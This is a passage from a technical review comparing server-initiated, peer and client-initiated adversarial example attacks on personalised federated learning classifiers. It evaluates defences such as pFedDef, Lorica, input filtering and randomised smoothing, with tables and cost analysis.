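If the attacker's source model was trained centrally, the federated model is the safer target in all three columns, and the paper concludes from this that federated learning resists transfer better. The federated model is more exposed than the centrally trained one, however, when the source model is also federated. The last row is therefore closer to a peer's situation than the second, since a peer's source model is federated by definition.

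Kim and colleagues' own figures support the explanation less well. FedEM was no more vulnerable to attacks from its peers than the single FedAvg model was to attacks from an outsider. That outsider is roughly comparable to an attacker with a substitute for a centralised model. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0.02 for FedAvg under the outsider's attack and 0.13 for FedEM under peer attack. On the other three data sets, the two accuracies were within 0.01 of each other.

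However, that outsider was unusually well equipped because its own model was trained with the same method. An attacker with less data or a different kind of network would have done less damage to the single model, and FedEM would have looked worse by comparison. Whether personalisation leaves clients more exposed than centralised training depends on how good a substitute model an outside attacker can build and how much of the victim's model each method shares with other clients.

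## Which attack is stronger when both are tried on the same models?

On any single victim, a client-initiated attack should be stronger than a server-initiated one, because it uses the gradients of the model it targets. How much stronger is unknown, because no published study appears to have run PGD from both w and v_i on the same personalised clients, with the same budget, and reported accuracy under attack for each. Fan and Chen study attacks by peers, as do Kim and colleagues. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuned models and from tests of Lorica, a method by Qi and colleagues for training personalised models to resist perturbations.

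### Fine-tuned models attacked from both sources

Wang and colleagues attacked their fine-tuned digit classifiers both directly and by transfer from w. The direct attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time and the transferred attacks 56.1%, but the two rates are not comparable because the transfer rate counts only images that had fooled w.

Suppose both attacks used the same images and budget, and 30% to 50% of the perturbed images fooled w. For the server-initiated attack to match the client-initiated one, v_i would also have to misclassify 40% to 44% of the images that failed to fool w. That seems like too many, so the client-initiated attack was probably stronger, by at most 31 percentage points.

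*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020), a paper on transfer learning outside federations, makes the comparison more deliberately. It takes an image network trained on one kind of data, fine-tunes it on another, and attacks the result with both white-box attacks, which use the fine-tuned network's own gradients, and adversarial examples made on the original network. It then combines the two results in one measure of transfer. Adversarial examples carried over better to a fine-tuned network than to one trained independently, and fine-tuning also made networks more robust to white-box attacks. Both effects narrow the gap between the attacks. A personalised model fine-tuned from w has the same relationship to its source, so the gap should also be narrower there than between unrelated models.

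### Lorica's two attackers

Qi and colleagues consider a white-box attacker, who has the parameters of the client's deployed model, and a grey-box attacker, who has only the public pre-trained model that all the clients started from. In their main experiment, 15 clients adapted ViT-B/16, an image model pre-trained on ImageNet, to a smaller data set. The original weights stayed frozen while each client trained a small add-on to the model's layers, which the server averaged, and a classifier, which stayed on the device. Each client then retrained a few selected layers on its own clean images.

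The white-box attacker used PGD, FGSM (a single gradient step) and SparseFool (which changes only a few pixels). The grey-box attacker used PAP, which manipulates the signals in the pre-trained model's lower layers to find one perturbation that works on many images. The table gives average accuracies for Lorica, its earlier version Sylva, and another personalised method called Per-LoRA. GTSRB is a set of photographs of traffic signs. All the models had trained on perturbed images.

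| Data | Method | Clean | FGSM (white-box) | PGD (white-box) | SparseFool (white-box) | PAP (grey-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Per-LoRA | 53.0% | 47.2% | 44.3% | 46.7% | 44.4% |
| | Sylva | 59.0% | 52.9% | 55.0% | 52.7% | 51.9% |
| | Lorica | 60.8% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 54.1% | 53.2% |
| STL-10 | Per-LoRA | 44.4% | 40.8% | 38.1% | 41.1% | 40.7% |
| | Sylva | 49.1% | 43.8% | 41.5% | 44.1% | 44.2% |
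| | Lorica | 52.1% | 44.3% | 44.1% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| GTSRB | Per-LoRA | 74.8% | 68.7% | 68.3% | 71.0% | 70.8% |
| | Sylva | 80.5% | 72.6% | 72.4% | 73.8% | 74.3% |
| | Lorica | 81.5% | 74.1% | 73.9% | 74.6% | 74.8% |

Qi and colleagues tested eleven methods on these three data sets. White-box PGD reduced accuracy further than PAP in 29 of the 33 cases, but only slightly. The average difference was 2.7 points on GTSRB, 2.1 on STL-10 and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, where all four exceptions occurred. At face value, an attacker gains almost nothing by stealing the deployed model instead of downloading the public one.

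That conclusion would be premature, because PGD and PAP differ in more than their source models. PGD computes a new perturbation for each image to raise the classification loss, while PAP uses one perturbation for many images and disturbs internal signals. Both differences should weaken PAP, yet it nearly matched PGD, which suggests that PGD performed poorly here.

Other results support this. PGD was the weakest of the four attacks against Lorica and Sylva on CIFAR-10, weaker even than a single gradient step. Some models were also more accurate under attack than on clean images. FedAvg with ordinary adversarial training was 12.5% accurate on clean CIFAR-100 images and 25.3% accurate under PGD. When Qi and colleagues used stronger PGD to train Lorica on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 57.4% on clean images and 59.1% under attack.

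An attacker can leave an image unchanged, so a competent attack cannot raise accuracy on the same images. Either the clean and perturbed tests differed in some other way, or the attacks often produced images easier to classify than the originals. In either case, a difference of two points is too small to rank the attackers.

The clients' data was also fairly similar. Under the default settings, a client's share of a class typically differed from the average by about 30%, for example 13% instead of 10%. Qi and colleagues tried data that varied more between clients, but tested those models only with PGD, so the results don't show whether the gap between the attackers grew.

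### Why a public model is a weaker source than the global model

Lorica's grey-box attacker has less of a client's model than a federated server does. The attacker has only the public pre-trained model, while the server also has the averaged add-on and lacks only the private classifier and the client's later changes. For ViT-B, the add-on has about 1.0 million trainable parameters, compared with 84.8 million for the full model, but it contains what the clients learned together about the task and about resisting perturbations. A server-initiated attack on these clients should therefore be stronger than the same attack computed from the public model.

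*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) provides some indirect support. It tested perturbations computed on one encoder against classifiers built on other encoders, all of which had undergone adversarial training. The classifiers were easier to defend when the two encoders had been pre-trained on different data sets. The global model has learned from the clients' data, including the victim's, so perturbations computed on it should transfer to the victim's model better than those computed on a model trained on public photographs.

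The attacker in *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) would be a better stand-in for the server. This attacker has both the pre-trained model and the images to be altered, and computes a separate perturbation for each image. Using this attack instead of PAP would remove one of the differences from PGD, but it would still not reproduce a server's access, because the attacker knows neither the fine-tuned parameters nor the structure of the finished model.

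### What should widen or narrow the gap

The linear approximation behind gradient alignment gives some predictions, which no experiment has yet tested on personalised models. Let r be the distance from an image to v_i's decision boundary along v_i's own gradient, and θ the angle between the gradients of w and v_i. Under an ℓ2 budget, the client-initiated attack succeeds if r is at most ε. The server-initiated attack makes only ε cos θ of progress in that direction. If F(t) is the share of correctly classified images with r ≤ t, and θ is the same for all of them, the difference between the success rates is

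$$F(\varepsilon) - F(\varepsilon \cos\theta)$$

Suppose the distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and cos θ is 0.7:

| Budget | Client-initiated success | Server-initiated success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 14% | 6 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| 1.0 | 100% | 70% | 30 points |
| 1.2 | 100% | 84% | 16 points |
| 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The gap should therefore be largest at intermediate budgets, because neither attack works at very small budgets and both work at large ones. In the example, a server-initiated attack needs a budget 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as large as a client-initiated one to do the same damage. That ratio would be more informative than the gap at a single budget.

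Some published budgets are too large to compare the attacks usefully. In the FedProx experiments by Xiong and colleagues, peer attacks alone reduced accuracy to below 1%. A client-initiated attack on the same images could have lowered accuracy by less than one more percentage point, even with much better gradients.

Longer fine-tuning should widen the gap, and it should weaken peer attacks even more. As a simple model, suppose each client's gradient is w's gradient plus a personal part of relative length a, and the personal parts are perpendicular to w's gradient and to each other. Then

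$$\cos(w, v_i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+a^2}}, \qquad \cos(v_j, v_i) = \frac{1}{1+a^2}$$

so the peer's alignment with the victim is the square of the global model's. If w keeps 80% of the full effect, a peer keeps 64%. Peers with similar data should do better than this, because their personal parts would point in similar directions.

The gap should also depend on what the client keeps private. It should be small under FedEM and under Ditto with a strong penalty, and larger under FedRep and FedBN if the server's substitutes for the private layers fit the client badly.

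Within a federation, clients with unusual data should have the largest gaps, particularly if they have few examples. FedAvg gives them little weight in w, so their models must change more during personalisation. These clients would be better protected than average against a server-initiated attack, but no better protected against an intruder who copies their model.

More PGD steps should help the client-initiated attack as long as they keep raising the loss on v_i. They should help the server-initiated attack less, as with Kim and colleagues' separately trained peers. The gap between the two attacks should therefore grow with the number of steps, and grow most when the models are far apart.

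### When the global model appears to be the better source

A server-initiated attack can still do more damage if the optimiser gets misleading gradients from v_i. For example, a model that has overfitted a small data set may give the correct class a probability so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, which happens when the difference is below about three parts in 100 million. The computed loss is then zero and part of its gradient disappears. The global model is usually less certain about the same image, so the optimiser may still be able to follow its gradients to the decision boundary.

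An attacker can reduce this problem by replacing the usual loss with the margin

$$M(v_i, x') = \max_{c \neq y} z_c(x') - z_y(x')$$

where z_c is the model's score for class c before it converts the scores to probabilities. The margin is positive exactly when the model prefers a wrong class, and it does not flatten out when the model is very confident. Maximising it also avoids the case in which the perturbation with the highest loss leaves the classification correct.

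Signs that an optimiser has failed include a single step doing more damage than many, random changes fooling the model where gradient steps do not, and accuracy staying well above zero even when the budget is large enough for the attacker to replace the whole image. The CIFAR-10 results for Lorica and Sylva show the first sign. Unequal budgets or step sizes could also produce this pattern, so the results do not prove that the gradients were misleading.

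To find out, an evaluator can repeat PGD from several random starting points, start it from the server-initiated perturbation, or use an attack that adapts its own step size. Qi and colleagues mention one such attack, APGD, in their review of earlier work but do not include it among the four attacks in their experiments. If these changes make the client-initiated attack stronger, the original result came from a flaw in the evaluation, and the victim was vulnerable all along to an intruder with its parameters.

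### A fair test

A fair test starts, for each client i, with the set S_i of test images that v_i classifies correctly before any attack. The success rate of an attack from source s is

$$R_i(s) = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in S_i : v_i(x+\delta_s) \neq y\}|}{|S_i|}$$

The experimenter would calculate this for s = w, s = v_i and s = v_j, using the same images, norm, budget, number of steps and loss function. In methods where the server lacks part of the classifier, the experimenter would also have to specify the substitute part and the images used to train it.

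The set S_i should depend only on the victim. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* counts only images that both the source and the target classify correctly, which is reasonable for measuring transfer between two models. Here that rule would exclude images that v_i gets right and w gets wrong, which are the images where personalisation helped. The remaining images would probably make the two models look more alike than they are.

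Since every source perturbs the same images, the results can be compared image by image. Suppose a client has 500 images in S_i:

| | Server-initiated attack succeeds | Server-initiated attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Client-initiated attack succeeds** | 300 | 100 |
| **Client-initiated attack fails** | 20 | 80 |

The client-initiated attack is stronger, with a success rate of 80% compared with 64% for the server-initiated attack. On 20 images, however, only the server-initiated attack succeeds. The client-initiated attack's optimiser failed on these images, because an attack that maximised the margin within the budget would succeed whenever any perturbation works, including the one from w. An attacker with both models can try both perturbations on its copy of v_i and use whichever works, which raises the success rate to 84%.

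The test also needs controls. When models are personalised by fine-tuning, v_i equals w before fine-tuning starts, so the two attacks should give the same result up to random variation. The experimenter can lengthen the fine-tuning in stages and measure the gap between the attacks at each stage. Adding random noise of the same size shows how many errors would occur without an attack, and testing a range of budgets shows whether the budget is so large that every attack succeeds.

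When peers are the attackers, the test should try each of the other clients as a source and report both the average and the best result. The best result is the worst case for the victim, but a real attacker usually cannot find out in advance which peer's model works best. The results should also include each client's gap between w and v_i, because an average over all victims can hide a few clients for whom w is useless and many for whom it is almost as good as v_i.

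One training run is not enough to compare the attacks. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, backdoor success under FedRep varied greatly between runs, partly because the rule for choosing the final model sometimes picked an early round, before the poison had built up. Although that experiment involved poisoning, the choice of round also matters in this comparison. A global model from round 20 and a personalised model from round 50 would differ for reasons unrelated to personalisation.

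### Strength against reach

An attacker who wants to fool many clients may prefer the global model even if it is the weaker source for each of them. If K clients receive the same altered input, the expected number fooled by a perturbation from w is the sum of their individual error probabilities. A perturbation from v_i is at full strength only against client i, and is a peer attack against the other clients.

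Suppose there are 1,000 clients, and that a perturbation computed from a client's own model fools that client 95% of the time, one from w fools any client 60% of the time, and one from another client's model 40% of the time. If the attacker sends a single perturbation to everyone, one from w fools 600 clients on average, and one from client i's model v_i fools about 401. To fool 950 on average, the attacker would have to steal all 1,000 personalised models and compute a perturbation for each. If the target is one particular hospital, though, that hospital's own v_i is clearly the better source.

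The average does not show how the successes are distributed. A spammer may need only one of ten recipients to open a message. If each filter has an independent 30% chance of letting the message through, at least one will accept it 97% of the time. That probability falls to 30% if the filters are so similar that they all make the same decision. Perturbations from w are likely to produce correlated results because they exploit weaknesses that the clients share. The spammer can compensate by computing perturbations for several different messages.

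To reach many clients, an attack also needs an input that many of them will process. The same email can go to thousands of people, but each hospital has its own scans. An attacker with w can compute a new perturbation for each scan, or look for a universal one, like PAP, that works on many images. A universal perturbation is useful when the attacker cannot see the image in advance, but it is weaker than one computed for a single image, because the best change for one image is rarely the best for another.

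The public pre-trained model has the widest reach, since it may be the starting point for many unrelated federations. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* warns that an attacker could release such a model and then use it to attack the systems that others fine-tune from it. The attacker would not need to join a federation or steal a client's model.

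## What makes a personalised model harder to fool by each route?

A small transferred perturbation of size ε raises the victim's loss by about ε‖g_v‖cos θ, so a defender can reduce either the norm of the victim's gradient g_v or cos θ, its alignment with the source's gradient. Making the personalised model v_i less like the attacker's source reduces cos θ, which weakens server-initiated and peer attacks. This doesn't help against an intruder who has copied v_i, because the source and victim are then the same model and cos θ is 1. To resist the intruder, the defender needs a model whose loss rises less for any perturbation of a given size.

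Suppose an attack built on w has 80% of the full effect on v_i. Halving cos θ reduces the server-initiated attack to 40% and leaves the client-initiated attack at 100%. Halving the length of g_v reduces the server-initiated attack to 40% and the client-initiated attack to 50%, so a shorter g_v helps against every source. Making v_i more different from w also has a drawback, since a model that has moved far from w may have learned misleading local cues.

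Secrecy is a third option, but a limited one, since the clients still need a readable w.

### Federated adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a model sturdier by training it on perturbed inputs with their correct labels. Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem, which the trainer solves approximately with PGD. The outer part is ordinary training on the resulting images. In the federated version, each client runs PGD on its own copy of the model and adds the perturbed images to its training data. It sends its update to the server as usual, but the perturbed images stay on the device.

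Kim and colleagues had each client perturb half of its images, using the same PGD settings that the attackers later used. Their method, pFedDef, adds adversarial training to FedEM. They compared it with federated adversarial training (FAT), which gives all clients one shared model, and with adversarial training done separately by each client.

| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under peer attack | Accuracy under outsider's attack |
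|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FAT | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| | Separate | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| | pFedDef | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| CelebA | FAT | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| | Separate | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| | pFedDef | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Fake News | FAT | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| | Separate | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| | pFedDef | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | FAT | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| | Separate | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
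| | pFedDef | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

On CIFAR-10, FAT almost eliminates the effect of an outsider's attack, but an attack by another client still lowers accuracy to 0.30. All FAT clients share one model, so the 0.30 is a white-box result and measures only the model's robustness.

The Fake News results show how misleading a transferred attack can be as a test of robustness. FAT loses no accuracy there when an outsider attacks, because the outsider's perturbations don't transfer to the model, but it loses all of its accuracy when a peer attacks. The model is therefore no more robust than before in any useful sense.

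The outsider may also have been too weak, because its model had apparently not undergone adversarial training. An outsider that knew of the defence could also train its substitute model on perturbed images, and the substitute's gradients would then probably be closer to the victim's. The 0.77 probably reflects accuracy against an outsider unaware of the defence.

### pFedDef

pFedDef tries to get both kinds of protection, with sturdiness from adversarial training and difference from FedEM's private mixing weights. The federation first chooses a target share ρ of perturbed training data, and each client states the largest share c_i that it can afford to produce. Every few rounds, each client runs PGD on its current personalised model and replaces the perturbed part of its data set. Between these updates, the clients train with FedEM in the normal way.

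Some devices are too slow to run PGD on many images, so pFedDef lets stronger clients do more. Each client starts with a share a_i equal to ρ, or to c_i if that is lower. Clients with capacity to spare then raise their shares in small steps, in random order, as long as this reduces

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big|\sum_i a_i\, n_i\, \pi_{i,m} \;-\; \rho\sum_i n_i\,\pi_{i,m}\Big|$$

where n_i is the size of client i's data set and π_{i,m} is its weight on component m. The expression compares the amount of perturbed data that each component receives with the amount it should receive. A weak client benefits because it uses the same components, which others have made sturdier.

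Suppose two clients have 1,000 images each, ρ is 0.5, and the weak client can't perturb any of its data while the strong one can perturb up to 70%. If both put 80% of their weight on component 1 and 20% on component 2, the strong client perturbs the full 70%, and the total shortfall drops from 500 images to 300. If the strong client's weights are reversed, it stops at 62.5%, because component 2 then has all the perturbed images it needs. Component 1, which the weak client mostly relies on, gets only 125 of the 500 it needs. Strong clients therefore mainly help clients with similar data.

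In Kim and colleagues' test, some clients could perturb up to 70% of their data and the rest could perturb none. Sharing the perturbation work this way raised accuracy under attack from other clients, most of all when few clients could perturb data, and left clean accuracy unchanged.

The scheme has a weakness that Kim and colleagues do not discuss. The calculation uses every client's mixing weights, which are the only part of a FedEM model that the server normally lacks. A server that collected them for this would hold each client's complete v_i, and its attack would amount to a client-initiated one. Secure aggregation could avoid this, since the formula needs only totals over all clients. Each client could then use those totals to work out whether to raise its share.

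### How much pFedDef gains, and from what

On CIFAR-10, pFedDef keeps 0.48 under peer attack, 60% more than FAT, but its clean accuracy is 0.66 against FAT's 0.80. If a share p of the inputs are peer attacks and the rest are clean, pFedDef gets more answers right when

$$0.66(1-p) + 0.48\,p \;>\; 0.80(1-p) + 0.30\,p$$

which requires p to be above 44%. Few classifiers face that many attacks. The choice therefore depends on how much worse a successful attack is than an ordinary mistake. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 7%. On CelebA there is no such dilemma, because the two methods have the same clean accuracy and pFedDef does almost twice as well against peers. Against the outsider, however, FAT does better on every data set.

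Kim and colleagues attribute part of the gain to greater differences between clients. Compared with FedEM, pFedDef raised the average distance between two clients' decision boundaries in the adversarial direction from 4.48 to 32.7. But adversarial training moves every model's boundary further from the image, so the gap between two boundaries can grow simply because both distances have grown. Gradient alignment does not have this problem, and it hardly changed, going from 0.78 to 0.85 (higher values mean less alignment) with a standard deviation of about 0.5 across clients. Most of the improvement over FedEM probably comes from more robust components.

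When Kim and colleagues made the clients' data more alike, pFedDef's accuracy under peer attack rose, while FedEM's did not. This also suggests that pFedDef does not rely mainly on differences between clients, because a defence that did should have become weaker.

Fine-tuning is much simpler than pFedDef and may work nearly as well against peer attacks. When FAT clients fine-tuned the shared model on their own data, their accuracy under peer attack rose to about the level of pFedDef, with the same eventual loss of clean accuracy as under FedAvg. The same extra training made little difference to pFedDef. A federation that already runs FAT could try fine-tuning before training three component models. However, fine-tuning does not protect against an intruder, and could even make the model less robust if the client uses only clean images.

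The attackers in these tests used the defence too, since each peer computed its perturbation on its own pFedDef model. Adding PGD steps reduced accuracy less for pFedDef than for FAT. Three colluding peers did better than one against plain FedEM, but not against pFedDef.

Kim and colleagues conclude from the collusion test that pFedDef would withstand an attacker who tries various mixing weights. The test is too mild to support that conclusion, because the colluders only averaged their finished perturbations. A peer or server that knows the defence would attack all three components at once. Kim and colleagues report no such attack on pFedDef, nor any attack computed from the victim's own model. An intruder would probably push accuracy below 0.48, and FAT's 0.30 is the nearest available indication of how far it would fall.

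### Lorica

Unlike pFedDef, Lorica has been through a test with the victim's own parameters. Qi and colleagues divided its training into two phases.

In phase 1, the clients do adversarial training together. The add-on to a frozen weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, and the client trains only one of them. In ViT-B, a 768-by-768 weight matrix has 589,824 entries, while the trainable part at Lorica's default setting has 3,072. The server averages these small parts. It also groups clients whose updates are similar and sends each client its group's average, called an expert.

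Each client then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_A + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_S + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_R$$

The first term is the loss on perturbed images, with more weight on rare classes. The second penalises differences between the model's predictions on an image and on its perturbed version. The third pulls the client's add-on towards a blend of the global add-on and the expert. This last term makes clients in a group more alike, which should make it easier for a peer to fool them, though its weight is only 0.001.

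Phase 2 retrains selected layers on clean images to recover clean accuracy. Each client chooses these layers by training one gate per layer to balance clean accuracy against robustness. The printed objective subtracts the loss on perturbed images, so minimising the objective would make the model less robust. The minus sign is probably a mistake, because giving this term more weight mostly made the model more robust on CIFAR-10.

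Qi and colleagues claim that Lorica improves clean accuracy by up to 55.0% and robustness by up to 35.3%. These are relative gains over FedAvg with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where Lorica had 60.8% clean accuracy compared with 39.3%, and 57.5% accuracy under PGD compared with 42.5%. Lorica's gains over Sylva are 1.8 percentage points in clean accuracy and 2.5 in robustness.

Differences of that size may be noise. Lorica's weight for a class with n images is proportional to

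$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^{\,n}}$$

With 15 clients on CIFAR-10, a client has about 330 images per class. For γ = 0.9 or 0.3, the term γⁿ is already negligible at 100 images, so all classes get practically the same weight. Switching between these values should therefore have no effect, but Qi and colleagues report that it lowered accuracy under PGD from 57.5% to 55.2% and clean accuracy from 60.8% to 57.4%. If the formula is right as printed, repeated runs of the same method can differ by two or three points.

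Lorica adds nothing random or hidden at prediction time, so an attacker needs only ordinary PGD on the deployed model to account for the whole defence. This holds only if PGD works properly, which is doubtful for the CIFAR-10 tests. Qi and colleagues did not test perturbations from a peer or from a server that has the averaged add-on.

### Filtering the input

Xiong and colleagues put a filter in front of the model. They treat an image as a matrix and apply singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a weighted sum of simple patterns. The filter changes the weights and puts the image back together:

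$$x = U\Sigma V^{T} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \hat{x} = U(\Sigma \odot M)V^{T}$$

The diagonal entries of Σ are the weights of the patterns, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Each client learns the mask M along with its model, so that it can reduce the weights of patterns that perturbations exploit. Only the diagonal of M matters, because every other entry of Σ is zero, so the filter has 32 adjustable numbers per colour channel for a CIFAR-10 image.

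The clients also use adversarial training, weighting clean and perturbed images equally. The table compares adversarial training alone with the full defence under the BIM attack.

| Data | Split | Network | FAT: clean | FAT: under attack | With filter: clean | With filter: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Even | VGG11 | 93.5% | 84.2% | 92.6% | 85.4% |
| | Even | WideResNet | 86.0% | 80.9% | 86.4% | 83.0% |
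| | Uneven | VGG11 | 86.1% | 49.0% | 83.6% | 53.6% |
| | Uneven | WideResNet | 74.5% | 47.4% | 77.5% | 56.5% |
| SVHN | Even | VGG11 | 95.7% | 54.1% | 95.7% | 61.6% |
| | Even | WideResNet | 95.7% | 60.4% | 95.5% | 64.0% |
| | Uneven | VGG11 | 93.6% | 32.9% | 94.1% | 36.3% |
| | Uneven | WideResNet | 90.8% | 25.7% | 92.0% | 28.8% |

Adversarial training provides most of the robustness, and the filter adds one to nine points. Uneven data makes the defended models much easier to fool, even though it should make the clients' models differ more and attacks harder to transfer between them. Uneven data evidently weakens adversarial training more than it hinders the attacker.

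Xiong and colleagues' explanation for the filter conflicts with their own theorem. They say the filter lowers G_max, the largest gradient with respect to the model's parameters. But in the theorem, a lower G_max tightens the limit on the difference between the attacker's and the victim's losses, and they define a small difference as good transfer. If the filter helps, it is more likely because it makes the model less sensitive to changes in the image.

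The figures for evenly split CIFAR-10 also look too good for a peer attack. Undefended clients lost nearly all their accuracy to attacks from peers, so their models must have been very similar, and a peer running the defended model should have had nearly white-box access. Yet FAT kept 84.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 93.5% on clean data. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, FAT kept that large a share of its clean accuracy only against the outsider, whose model had apparently not undergone adversarial training. The comparison is loose because the budgets and networks differ, but Xiong and colleagues do not say whether the attacker's source model included the adversarial training and the filter, as a real peer's would.

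An attacker who knows about the defence would put the filter inside its source model and compute gradients through it, using its own mask as an estimate of the victim's. Xiong and colleagues do not report testing this attack, or one that uses the victim's own parameters. Their results support the filter as a defence against a peer or server that does not account for it.

### Random noise and parameter sensitivity

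Fan and Chen propose a defence with three parts: random noise on the input, "input-scaled trace regularization" and "parameter sensitivity maximization". Their abstract doesn't define these parts or give accuracies under attack.

Noise is the easiest to interpret. If the victim adds a fresh random change to each input, a perturbation that only just crosses the decision boundary may end up back on the right side. An attacker who knows this can average the gradient over N random draws ξ_k of its own:

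$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\nabla_{x} L(s,\;x+\delta+\xi_k,\;y)$$

Averaging the gradient over many draws of the noise favours perturbations that work for most draws. With 100 draws, the random error in the gradient falls to a tenth of its size for one draw, at 100 times the computation. Noise should therefore be tested as a defence against this attack, whichever model supplies the gradients. The abstract mentions no attacker who adapts in this way.

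The other two parts are terms that the client adds to its training loss. A trace penalty usually limits the curvature of the loss, which would make the model more robust to perturbations from every source. Parameter sensitivity sounds like the opposite of the bound κ, which limited how much effect a perturbation can lose between two models at a given distance. If a small change in parameters greatly alters the loss on a perturbed image, a perturbation from w or v_j is less likely to keep its effect on v_i. An intruder would be unaffected, because its copy of v_i has the same parameters. These interpretations are based on the terms' names, and the terms may work differently.

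### Randomised smoothing

All the defences so far rest on experiments with particular attacks, so a better attack may defeat them. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee instead. The client replaces its classifier f with the average of f's predictions over many noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\xi)\big]$$

Here ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel value. If the most likely class has average probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

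$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The reason is that a small shift of the image barely changes the set of noisy copies. The copies of x and of x + δ largely overlap, so their averages cannot differ by much.

The guarantee covers every perturbation of that length, including those computed from w, from a peer's model or from v_i itself, and it holds even if the attacker knows all about the defence. But it guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, so a wrong prediction can also be certified. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at radius R, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least R.

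The radii are small. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64. This is about 3/255 per value when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1. The client estimates p_A from a finite number of noisy copies, which limits R further. If all 100,000 copies get the same answer and the client accepts a 0.1% risk of a false certificate, R is about 1.9. That just covers a change of 8/255 to every value and is well below the 4.5 that Kim and colleagues allowed, assuming they used the same pixel scale.

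Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, studied how personalisation affects certified robustness. They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and certified it against changes in pixel values, rotation and shifting of the image. With four clients, each had enough data to do well alone, but with 10 or 20, federated training improved robustness by more than 20% in some cases.

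Fine-tuning made little difference to certified robustness when the global model had already trained on noisy or rotated images, but it helped a great deal when the federation had trained for accuracy alone and each client introduced such images while personalising. A client can therefore gain some certified robustness even if the others train only for accuracy. For small σ, this approach also worked better than robust training from scratch on the client's own data, and it took much less computation. For larger σ, the two performed about equally well.

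Alfarra and colleagues then used a penalty like Ditto's to vary how far each model could move from the average of all the clients' models, and certified robustness fell as the models moved away. Kim and colleagues found the opposite for peer attacks, where further tuning made FAT clients safer. These results are compatible because moving away from other clients makes their perturbations fail, while a certificate covers every perturbation within the radius, including those that no peer would find. A client can therefore become safer from its peers while becoming easier for an intruder to fool.

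Alfarra and colleagues divided the data among clients at random, so a client that personalised its model had nothing distinctive to learn from its own data and lost the benefit of the other clients' data. If the clients' data differed, personalisation might reduce certified robustness less, or even increase it.

### What the defences cost

The most visible drawback is lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered it from 0.93 to 0.80 for FedAvg and from 0.76 to 0.66 for FedEM. On CelebA the change was at most 0.03, and on Fake News and CIFAR-100 some methods became slightly more accurate. With smoothing, more noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to classify.

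Adversarial training also takes more computation. Each PGD step takes about as much work as one ordinary training step on the same image, so a client that makes fresh ten-step perturbations for half of its images on every pass does about six times the usual work. Kim and colleagues found that pFedDef gained little from perturbing more than 30% of the data or using more than five steps. Staying within those limits would reduce the work to 2.5 times the usual amount. pFedDef also saves computation by reusing perturbed images for several rounds, and replacing them too often made it less robust. However, training three components roughly triples the computation, as it does in FedEM.

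Training Lorica with three PGD steps instead of ten lowered its accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 57.5% to 50.7% and raised its clean accuracy from 60.8% to 61.5%. Even with Lorica's small add-on, training is slow on modest hardware. One pass with ViT-B took about 800 seconds on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer used in vehicles, compared with about 1,130 seconds for full adversarial training. At that rate, phase 1, with five passes in each of 50 rounds, takes about 56 hours.

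Smoothing shifts the computation to prediction time. Alfarra and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of an image to choose the class and 100,000 to certify the radius. If the model needs a millisecond per copy, the prediction takes a tenth of a second and the certificate takes 100 seconds. A hospital could wait that long for a doubtful scan, but someone typing on a keyboard could not wait that long for every word.

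The methods differ most in how much they communicate. FAT sends no more than FedAvg, and pFedDef sends three models instead of one. Lorica sends only its add-on, which cut upload time from 15 seconds to 0.8 for ViT-B on an RTX 4090, and from 50 seconds to 0.8 for the larger ViT-L. Smoothing needs no communication because each client applies it to its own finished model.
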